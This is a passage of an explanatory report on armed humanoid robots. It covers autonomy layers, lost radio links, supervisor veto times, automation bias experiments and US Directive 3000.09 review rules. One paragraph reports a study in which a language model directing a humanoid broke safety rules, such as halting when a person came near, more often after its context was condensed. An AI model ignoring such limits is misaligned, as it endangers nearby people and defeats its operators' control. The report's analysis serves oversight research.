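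Planning is the easiest layer for a person to take over, because the steps come slowly enough for an operator to dictate each one. Software that plans for itself may choose steps nobody asked for. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a robot with a towel to put away folded it first, because the model predicted that this was more likely to succeed than placing it directly. That was sensible, but a robot that chose its route through a building the same way might go through a flat full of people because the corridor had more rubble.

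### Recognising people and things

Every layer above walking depends on recognising what the cameras see. Calvert's robot used a detection network to find the door panel and the handle. After pulling, it checked whether the panel was where an open door should be. When a person on the other side pulled the door out of its hand, the robot detected the failure and tried again.

Recognition is much weaker in unfamiliar places. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) reports that the success rates of ACT and a second policy dropped to nearly zero when testers changed the background and added distracting objects. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), ACT succeeded 18% of the time in familiar settings and 8% in new ones. These figures combine visual and movement errors, and newer models do better, but a robot sent into a stranger's home will always be in a new setting.

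The tests also involve household objects such as bread, bowls and towels, so they cannot show how often a robot would fail to tell a fighter from a civilian. That is a different kind of problem, because the answer can change while the robot watches. For example, the robot must not shoot a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, though he looks much as he did a second earlier. Robert Griffin, one of Calvert's co-authors, told the BBC that autonomous systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet", and that soldiers can defeat them by doing unusual things.

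A person can do the recognising from a distance if the video is good enough. This layer therefore needs the best connection, because live video takes far more data than a command to stop.

### Choosing a target and pulling the trigger

The last layer is technically the simplest. Once software has labelled the people in view, the robot needs only a rule for which labels to attack and a way to fire. An operator can control this layer with one button. There is no confirmed case of a humanoid firing in combat, so it is unknown how reliably one would hit what it aimed at.

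Foundation promises human control, and 24 Kanal describes a concept in which automation may handle movement, navigation and object recognition while a person confirms any use of the weapon. The Next Web sees a tension between that promise and the company's aim to "reduce teleoperation needs over time". The two are compatible in principle, because a robot could do everything else by itself and still wait for permission to shoot. But an operator who no longer steers the robot will know less about the building and the people in it when asked for that permission.

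The human shape also makes it harder to ensure that a weapon fires only with the operator's approval. A gun on a remote-controlled mount can fire through an electrical circuit, which engineers can wire so that no current flows without the operator's signal. A humanoid holding an ordinary rifle pulls the trigger with its finger, and the software that moves the finger also keeps the hand closed around the grip. Unless the rifle itself has a lock, only the robot's software enforces the need for approval, and a faulty hand movement could fire the weapon without any decision to shoot.

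### Deaths without a decision to shoot

When companies and officials talk of a human in the loop, they usually mean the last layer, but the other four can also lead to deaths. According to Népszava, Foundation tested mapping interiors and clearing buildings in Ukraine. Suppose a robot enters a flat first and marks the back room as empty because the family there is lying behind an overturned wardrobe. The soldiers outside then throw in a grenade. A person decided to use force, but based that decision on the robot's mistake.

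Falls are also dangerous. The Phantom weighs 80 kilograms and could crush a wounded soldier if it fell on a staircase. If it falls while holding a loaded rifle, the barrel swings across anyone nearby as the hand tightens its grip.

Planning errors can be just as deadly. bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, citing TIME, reports that Foundation is preparing trials with the US Marines in which robots learn to place explosives on doors. A robot could put a charge on the wrong door without choosing a human target or pulling a trigger. If a person has to press the detonator, he is formally in the loop, but he needs to see which door the charge is on. Promising that a human will decide therefore means little unless the promise also covers what that person can check beforehand.

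### When the link breaks

When the robot loses its link to the operator, all five layers may have to work unaided. If the operator's picture stutters, the robot's software first has to determine whether the connection has gone or is only slow. If it waits a tenth of a second before deciding, the robot will keep halting needlessly, but if it waits five seconds, the robot may spend that time following an old command, such as "walk forward", into a room the operator has never seen.

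Designers must also decide when a permission to fire expires. An operator may have approved a shot at a man in a window just before the screen went dark. If the man has moved and someone else now stands there, the approval no longer applies, so a careful design would cancel it as soon as tracking failed or a few seconds had passed.

When a robot loses contact with its operator, it follows whatever response its designers built in. In Calvert's system, the task runs on the robot, and the operator uses a console to start, watch, edit and pause it. If communications degrade, the robot either carries on or stops in a controlled way, depending on logic written beforehand. When the link returns, the operator can inspect the task and resume it. This is good engineering for a robot that opens doors, but with an armed robot it means that someone may have decided weeks before the battle whether it would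 use force.

There are four main responses.

| Response | Cost in the field | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The robot may block a doorway, draw fire or fall into enemy hands, and it uses power just to stay upright | Nobody can start a new attack, and the robot can do little other harm |
| Withdraw | Soldiers lose its help, and it has to find its own way back | Nobody can start a new attack, but the robot moves among people unsupervised |
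| Continue the task without firing | It can finish mapping or carrying, but can't defend itself or anyone else | A person keeps control of firing and loses control of the other layers |
| Continue with authority to fire | It goes on fighting, and may shoot civilians or its own side | Nobody can approve or stop an attack until the link returns |

If a robot freezes whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it with a jammer. Letting it fire without a link avoids that weakness but creates an equally bad one, since the enemy can then end human supervision by jamming the link, perhaps in a street full of civilians. A better default for an armed humanoid would be to lock the weapon at once, walk back to the last place where it had a signal and try to reconnect. This would leave soldiers without fire they were counting on, so they would have to plan as though the robot might stop shooting at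 any moment.

The Pentagon's policy leaves designers some discretion over lost links. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 dropped the explicit rule on them, but it lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure and directs designers to minimise the consequences. But the Department of Defense adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

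The revision also made some supervisors more dependent on the network. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the old rules exempted certain defensive weapons from senior review only if people were stationed with them. Those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text drops that condition for weapons that attack equipment, so the supervisor may be somewhere else and able to veto an attack only while the connection works.

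### Why humanoids would lose contact often

Radio works poorly in the places where companies want to use humanoids. NextGenDefense lists confined spaces, buildings and caves among the Phantom's possible tasks, and bzh.life adds bunkers and low shelters that drones can't reach. Concrete, steel and earth weaken radio signals, and a bend in a tunnel can block them. An operator might have a clear picture while the robot is at the front door and lose it two rooms later, when the robot meets the people inside.

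Jamming is also easier at close range. In open air, the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is two kilometres from the robot and an enemy jammer of equal power is 50 metres away, the jammer is 40 times closer, so its signal is about 1,600 times stronger when it reaches the robot. Directional antennas, rapid changes of frequency and small relay stations dropped along the way all help. A cable avoids jamming, but it has to follow the robot around corners and through doors that may swing shut on it.

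### Seconds for a drone, minutes for a humanoid

Supporters of armed humanoids can point out that attack drones such as the Switchblade already finish some attacks by themselves when jamming or terrain cuts the signal near the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Somebody may walk into the blast area in that time and nobody can call the drone off, but it is attacking one object that a person chose, and it destroys itself in the attack.

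A humanoid searching a building would need autonomy for much longer. Calvert's robot took 45 seconds to get through one pull door, and Xue's took about 15 seconds a door. At those speeds, five doors would take roughly one to four minutes, not counting time spent searching the rooms. In each room the robot might meet people its operator had never seen and so could not have chosen as targets beforehand, and a robot with a rifle could attack several of them one after another.

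The comparison with drones does support one limited use of autonomy. If an operator has approved a shot at a particular man and the link fails while the robot still has him in view, finishing that shot resembles a drone's final dive. The comparison doesn't support letting the robot go into the next room and choose someone else. A humanoid also needs to act without its operator less often, because a robot standing in a corridor can usually wait for the link to return, while a drone seconds from impact rarely can.

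## When human supervision works and when it fails

Even with a perfect radio link, a supervisor may have little real control over an armed robot. To meaningfully approve or veto an attack, the supervisor needs time to decide, information about the target, attention to give it, and the authority to say no. Without all four, the supervisor may press a button, or leave it alone, without having made a decision.

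### What a supervisor needs

Suppose again that a robot guards a damaged apartment block and marks a man in a doorway as an enemy. How fast the robot's operator can judge the man depends partly on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised simulated drones, dealt with an interruption and then made a decision. The median time to a first decision was 4 to 5 seconds for simple decisions and 7 to 11 seconds for complex ones. With a ten-second limit for a veto, about half of the decisions in the slowest group would have come too late.

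The operator also has to know more than the label on his screen shows. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work and published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, lists what a person who authorises an attack should know. The list includes how the weapon is likely to perform, what the target is and whether civilians are nearby. An operator is more likely to look twice at a man with a limp if he knows that his robot's software sometimes mistakes a crutch for a rifle at dusk.

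Attention is harder to guarantee, because a supervisor can have a clear picture and a full minute and still be looking at another screen.

Authority depends partly on superiors, who must let a soldier refuse a target without punishment, and partly on the options the system offers. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing drone flights had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. The researchers disabled some actions in some conditions, and in the last trial every available action led to a crash. An operator in that position may be blamed for his choice even though no available action could save the drone.

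A veto also works only if the robot obeys it. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested whether language models would follow safety rules while directing a Unitree G1, an unarmed Chinese humanoid. One rule required the robot to halt whenever a person came within half a metre. Most of the tests used only text and invented sensor readings. In sessions of 100 commands, the Claude and Gemini models rarely or never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke them as many as 13 times. Its average rose from 3.8 to 7.2 violations per session when the researchers condensed the older parts of the conversation.

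These were small models, and newer ones may well do better. But median response times ranged from 1.3 to 5.9 seconds, so a stop command routed through a language model could use up more than half of a ten-second window. Bajrami and colleagues favour simple, deterministic monitors for hard limits. For an armed robot, that would mean a stop button that locks the weapon without going through the language model.

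### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that three aircrew died. Like the Phalanx gun, the Patriot can work with its crew either in or on the loop.

US Central Command investigated and concluded that the crew that shot down the British Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the mistake to a failure of the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified the Tornado as friendly by answering a coded radio signal.

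The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) put the time available to the Patriot crew at 60 seconds. That is six times as long as a ten-second veto window, so lack of time was probably not the whole problem. The crew also lacked independent information. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. If an icon is wrong, an operator learns nothing new about the aircraft by studying it longer.

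The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance throughout the campaign and reported that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The board cautioned that it often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Communication with other radars and headquarters was so limited that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

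The board thought that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In this campaign, however, the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Patriots mistakenly attacked two friendly aircraft, an error rate of roughly one in 20,000 flights. But those two were almost one in five of the 11 missiles and aircraft that the Patriots attacked in the board's account. A crew could trust the software because it was nearly always right about passing aircraft, and still have good reason to doubt it when it identified a target.

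The same arithmetic would apply to a robot in a town where civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Even if the robot misidentifies only a small percentage of civilians as fighters, a large share of the targets it proposes to the supervisor can be civilians.

These accounts do not show whether the crews approved the shots or failed to stop them. Central Command says the crew fired on the Tornado, while the board describes a mostly automatic protocol. The distinction may have made little difference to the people in the aircraft, because the crew would have relied on the same false identification either way. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

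People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In the CNAS paper, Work attributes the disaster to mental overload and argues that better automation might have prevented it.

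### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's good advice. Researchers can measure both by giving people machine advice already known to be right or wrong.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of participants changing their answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most.

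This suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people more willing to follow it, and that more knowledge makes them less willing. But some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no weapon to fire and no responsibility for a real aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

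Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. A more useful figure for judging supervision is how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, that rate was an estimated 8.3% for cadets, or about one wrong recommendation in 12, and 18.2% for civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it because the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets knew more about AI, took the survey three years later than the civilians and were much better at the task before receiving any advice. They identified 77% of practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers.

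Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The researchers count a person as following advice only if he changes his answer, and the number of trials suggests that they include trials in which the AI agreed with him from the start. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 trials should have had AI advice of any kind, and the comparison uses 516. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept his answer would therefore seem to count as having rejected good advice.

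People followed bad advice far more often in an experiment with a humanoid. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember the symbol. A life-sized humanoid, either physically present or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Finally, they decided whether to launch a missile.

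When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before its advice to 53.8% afterward, close to chance. They could look at the final image for as long as they liked, so time pressure cannot explain these results. The robot had also told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

The results of the two experiments probably differ partly because the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. Participants who kept their answers against the robot's advice had been more confident initially than those who changed them. A recording of the last few seconds might therefore help a robot's supervisor more than a longer countdown over a still picture.

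The robot's human shape seems to have mattered less. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to people's decisions. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, people trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than the least humanlike. The researchers say the task was not meant to reproduce military targeting.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice given after a longer working relationship. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with either a human adviser or a Furhat, a robotic head with an animated face that the researchers classify as humanoid. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with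 a human.

The robot was therefore about as persuasive as the person. But the study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Nearly all the cadets who had changed their minds did so again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians, which suggests that a supervisor's judgment may depend heavily on the last recommendation.

### Watching for a rare mistake

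A person on the loop is most likely to fail by not intervening when he should stop an attack. Kahn's experiment couldn't test this error, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The experiment is therefore more relevant to approving attacks than to vetoing them.

Research on vigilance is more relevant to the veto. British psychologists began studying it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines, and they found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour. Reliable machines can add to the problem. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

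Suppose one in 500 of a robot's proposed targets is wrong. A supervisor might see only correct targets for several days, then have ten seconds to notice a wrong one. A more accurate robot would propose fewer wrong targets, but the supervisor might also catch a smaller share of them. The more accurate robot could still be safer overall, but this possible drop in the supervisor's performance is a reason to test the person and the machine together. A supervisor who catches nine in ten errors with an unreliable prototype may catch a smaller share with the finished product.

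One remedy is for the robot to ask for help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment, with one operator and one simulated tracked robot in a tunnel, on whether novices prefer this to watching for trouble themselves. An armed robot that asked for help would have to hold fire until the operator answered, which would put the operator back in the loop for that target. But software can ask only when it registers uncertainty, and it may be wrong without registering any.

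Before sending armed humanoids into combat, an army could run an exercise with actors and no ammunition to measure how often its soldiers stop attacks on the wrong targets. It could include a known number of wrong targets and count how many of those attacks the soldiers stopped, first when the robot needed their approval to fire and then when it fired unless they objected. None of the experiments described here put anyone in charge of an armed humanoid. Holbrook's and Tossell's robots gave advice, and Bajrami's had no weapon.

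### One supervisor and several robots

An army saves few soldiers if every robot needs its own operator, so commanders will want one person to supervise several. A simple calculation with assumed figures, not measurements from any army, illustrates what happens as the number of robots per person grows.

Suppose each robot flags a possible target once a minute on average. A supervisor needs 6 seconds on average to review a case, and the veto window is 10 seconds. Flags arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the supervisor takes cases in the order they arrive.

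With *n* robots, *n*/60 cases arrive each second, and the supervisor can complete an average of 1/6 of a case per second. The difference between these rates is his spare capacity. In the standard model of such a queue, the chance that a case takes longer than 10 seconds, including any wait before the review starts, is

exp(−(1/6 − *n*/60) × 10)

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. With one robot, the power is −1.5 and the chance is about 22%.

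| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Cases that take longer than 10 seconds | Average time from flag to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 6.7 seconds |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 7.5 seconds |
| 4 | 40% | 37% | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 60% | 51% | 15 seconds |

With six robots, the supervisor is idle 40% of the time but still misses the deadline in more than half of the cases. With the supervisor on the loop, the robots would fire in those cases without a completed review, about 185 times an hour. With the supervisor in the loop, they would wait for the review. An officer who looked only at the supervisor's idle time might wrongly conclude that the supervisor could handle a seventh robot.

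Most of the failures with a single robot happen because some cases are hard, not because cases wait in a queue. Even if the supervisor were always free, about 19% of reviews would take longer than 10 seconds, so giving every robot its own supervisor would not make a ten-second window safe. A longer window helps much more. To bring late reviews down to 5%, the window would have to be about 20 seconds for one robot and 45 seconds for six.

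The assumed average of 6 seconds per review is reasonable for easy cases. In this model it corresponds to a median of about 4 seconds, close to the time for simple decisions in *Eyes on the Mission*. Complex decisions in that experiment had medians of 7 to 11 seconds, and a median of 7 corresponds to an average of about 10. If reviews took that average of 10 seconds, 43% would be late with one robot. Six robots would create a minute of review work every minute, and with random arrivals the backlog would keep growing.

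Some of the model's omissions make its results too optimistic. In a fight, several robots may flag people in the same street at once, which creates longer queues than random arrivals do. The model also ignores fatigue and counts every review that finishes in time as a success, even if the supervisor reaches the wrong answer.

Other assumptions make the results too pessimistic. Real review times may vary less than in the model, and a supervisor under pressure may work faster, though probably less carefully. He could also skip cases in which the robot had already fired and turn to those he could still affect. A robot that rarely met anyone would flag far fewer than one target a minute. The percentages are rough, but they show that a supervisor who has spare time on average may still not review every case promptly.

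### Hurried approval or limited supervision

Approval does not always give more control than a veto. An in-the-loop operator may have to judge a long queue of cases in an hour, and he can keep up by pressing "yes" each time. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns more generally that time pressure may make oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful in practice". DiNapoli's objection that the loop sets no standard for a person's involvement also applies here.

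The experiments lend this some support. The cadets accepted some bad advice that they could have checked, and Holbrook's participants accepted most of the bad advice that they had no way to check. But no experiment here measured soldiers approving hundreds of real targets, and a well-known wartime example is disputed. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge targets that an AI system called Lavender proposed in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and say that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the decisive choice was the commanders' choice of that level, which they made before officers judged the targets.

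Waiting for approval can also lead to deaths. In the CNAS paper, Work calls a rule requiring people to supervise every weapon in real time "neither realistic nor desirable". His example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Approving every attack separately would take 40 operators. He warns that commanders might instead turn to less precise weapons and kill more civilians.

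This is a good argument against requiring approval for each of the 40 munitions, but it has little bearing on a humanoid, which would meet people nobody had chosen as targets beforehand. A stronger example would be an enemy who raises a rifle at the soldiers behind the humanoid. One of those soldiers might die during a 15-second wait for approval, although nobody has published a measurement of how often this would happen.

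Work's better argument is that strict limits on where and what a weapon attacks can matter more than human supervision. The American CAPTOR, a naval mine fielded in 1979, released a torpedo at submarines without human approval. It was laid in deep water, did not attack surface ships and responded only to a particular kind of sound, and friendly submarine crews knew which areas to avoid. Under those conditions, the mine might well have been safer than a tired sailor approving attacks on contacts he could barely distinguish.

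A humanoid would rarely have such clear limits, because its main advantage is that it can work in places built for people. But an army could confine it to a sealed tunnel or a fenced depot, let it fire only at armed drones, and give the supervisor a minute to object. In the queue model, fewer than 2% of reviews would then be late, even with six robots. This arrangement might be safer than having an operator approve six human targets a minute in a town.

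But a longer veto window weakens the case for using a veto instead of requiring approval. If a supervisor has time to judge a target before the robot fires, he also has time to approve it. A veto saves a careful supervisor little more than the press of a button, because he still has to check each target to know whether the machine is wrong. The extra attacks an on-the-loop robot makes are mostly ones that nobody decided on in time. Those attacks may be worth the risk when missiles are approaching a ship, or when soldiers beside the robot are under fire. They are much harder to justify when the robot is alone in a corridor and its operator is safe in a cellar, because waiting then puts only a machine at risk.

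## "Appropriate levels of human judgment": what US rules require

US policy does not forbid a weapon that selects and attacks people without a person approving each attack. Such a weapon must pass tests and a legal review, and senior officials must approve it twice unless the deputy secretary of defense waives that step. These rules are in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, whose main standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

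### What counts as judgment

The standard is mainly a design rule. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be built so that people can exercise this judgment. The standard does not specify when a person must exercise it, how long the decision should take or how many attacks one decision may cover. A separate rule requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force.

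The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "target selection" but not "appropriate". According to Just Security, the vagueness is deliberate. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the appropriate level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives several examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) of what the Pentagon accepts as human judgment. In the first, a commander authorises the use of the Phalanx gun to protect the ship, and a sailor switches it to automatic mode when more missiles are coming than a person can handle. Both have exercised judgment, although nobody approves each burst of fire.

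Horowitz then imagines a future missile that uses image recognition to look for an enemy aircraft after launch, where no radio link works and nobody can call it back. He still finds enough human judgment in the commander's decision to authorise force and the operator's decision to launch. He takes the same view of an uncrewed aircraft sent to shoot down enemy bombers, because the commander who sent it would be accountable for what it did.

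People can therefore exercise the required judgment before the machine has found anything to attack. This is reasonable when the targets are bombers, because few other things in a war zone look like one. A commander who sent a humanoid into a house to attack any fighters inside would also have made a decision, but without knowing anything about any man it met on the stairs. The directive leaves it to the officials who review the weapon to determine whether that decision would be enough.

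### The belief that a human must be in the loop

Senior officers have often described US policy as stricter than it is. Gregory Allen collected examples in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In one, Colonel Pelini claimed that policy did not let him take the human out of the loop. Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong" and that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a rule. The directive even exempts many of the anti-drone weapons Pelini worked on from the extra review.

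General Mike Murray, then head of the command that plans the US Army's future equipment, made a similar mistake in April 2021. He said that a person had to take part in any decision to have "a lethal effect against another human", and that he thought this was well within current policy. The news site Breaking Defense, which reported his remarks, went further and called the requirement official policy. Two years later, its article *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) correctly reported that the revised directive still did not forbid autonomous weapons.

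Allen was writing about the 2012 directive, but the 2023 revision did not add a requirement for a human in the loop. Horowitz says the drafters left the phrase "human in the loop" out of the revision on purpose. He reports that many people in the Pentagon believed the 2012 directive banned autonomous weapons altogether.

Part of the confusion arises because people are talking about different decisions. Horowitz distinguishes the tactical level, where someone uses a particular weapon, from the operational level, where someone approves a mission and sends forces to carry it out. A human is always responsible at the operational level. An official who promises that there will always be a human in the loop may be right about the mission but mislead his audience into thinking that a human will decide on each shot.

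Therefore, if Foundation's promise of human control means that a human must approve every shot, it is stricter than US policy. The company set this condition itself, and the directive would not require the company to keep it.

### Tests for every armed robot

The directive's testing rules apply to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, lethal or not, but not to unarmed machines. A humanoid given a rifle would come under the rules, but the same robot is outside the directive if it only carries ammunition or maps rooms, even if its mistakes lead soldiers to attack the wrong people.

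The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. In tests of a humanoid, the people playing the enemy might have learned that its cameras lose track of anyone lying behind a sofa. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, check whether hackers can interfere with the weapon, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

After the first full trials, testers must check that the safety features still work whenever engineers change the software, and they must also test any new or revised way of operating. This matters for humanoids because one network may control several parts of the body. For example, a new walking program could make the robot steadier on stairs but also change where its rifle points when it stumbles.

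Some of the rules address the problems of supervision. The controls must show operators which actions they have to perform and which the weapon will perform, give clear feedback on the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

The directive does not, however, state how often a weapon may attack the wrong person. It requires only that testing be sufficient given the harm a mistake could cause. An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A robot that mistakes one civilian in a thousand for a fighter could pass or fail, depending on those thresholds and the officials who apply them.

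### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions also needs approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. Formal development starts roughly when a programme has a settled preliminary design and begins engineering a weapon for service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve that step. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

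The first review mostly examines designs and plans. Among other things, officials check that the design lets people exercise judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. To pass the second review, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and demonstrations must have shown that operators can use it with the judgment and care the directive requires. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour, and lawyers must have finished their review.

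Research, early prototypes and experiments do not need senior approval. A laboratory could build a humanoid that chooses its own targets and test its weapons on a range without the three officials' approval. The definition of fielding limits this exemption by covering prototypes once a unit puts them into operational use, but it excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments" and does not address experiments in a war zone. If a unit took two prototype armed humanoids to the front to learn how they performed, its commander could call this a trial, even though the robots could shoot people.

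Under the 2023 text, an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Allen had warned in a 2022 CSIS article that requiring a new review every time engineers retrained the software might become an insurmountable barrier. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who makes that decision.

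It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are because the public has never seen the result of one. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, knew of no weapon that had gone through the process, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.

Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get approval. He saw this as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigour, but it is weak evidence. Programme managers may have stayed away because the review was demanding, but they may also have believed that autonomous weapons were illegal, or kept a person in charge of selecting targets so that their weapons counted as semi-autonomous. The last would be a real effect of the policy, but it would not show how carefully the three officials would examine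 a robot submitted to them.

### Exemptions for attacks on equipment

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
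- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

Every exemption for autonomous weapons covers only attacks on "materiel", the military word for equipment. A weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs senior review, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it, and even if it only defends a base or uses non-lethal force.

The directive does not explain how the exemption applies to vehicles with people inside. A truck speeding towards a gate is equipment, but its driver is a person, so a cautious programme manager would ask for a review.

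Managers are supposed to document their reasons for using an exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require them to publish those documents.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in a case of "urgent military need" if any of four senior officials requests it. The directive does not define urgent need or put a time limit on the waiver. The rules on design, testing and legal review still apply, but the three officials would no longer check whether the weapon met them, when its developers would be under pressure to hurry.

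### A sentry and a robot that enters first

Suppose the US Army buys two armed humanoids, one to guard the fence of a base and one to enter houses ahead of soldiers. The table classifies them under the 2023 text.

| Robot | How it attacks | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | A soldier selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Sentry | It selects attacking drones, and a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if the attack is very fast or involves many drones |
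| Sentry | It selects people, and a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice |
| House robot | A soldier selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| House robot | It selects people, and a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice |
| House robot | It selects people, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The review the sentry needs depends on what it targets. If it shoots only at drones attacking the base, it resembles a Phalanx gun, and the ordinary checks for new weapons are enough. If engineers let the same robot select people climbing the fence as targets, the three officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, even though the soldier supervising it may have the same screen and stop button in both cases.

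Such a sentry might get approval for a very limited task, such as guarding the strip between two fences behind warning signs. Few people have an innocent reason to be there, and the army could give the supervisor a long time to object. The reviewers would still have to consider the possibility of a drunken soldier taking a shortcut or a child chasing a ball.

The house robot is easier to classify but much harder to approve. If its operator selects every target, it is semi-autonomous, and the army could put it into service without senior review under this directive, though it would still have to complete the tests and the legal review. Since the companies promise human control, the first American humanoid to carry a rifle might well enter service this way.

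Now suppose the operator instructs the robot to shoot anyone inside who has a gun. He has described a class of people without selecting particular ones, so the robot is autonomous because it selects its own targets. None of the exemptions applies, because the targets are people and the robot is not defending a base.

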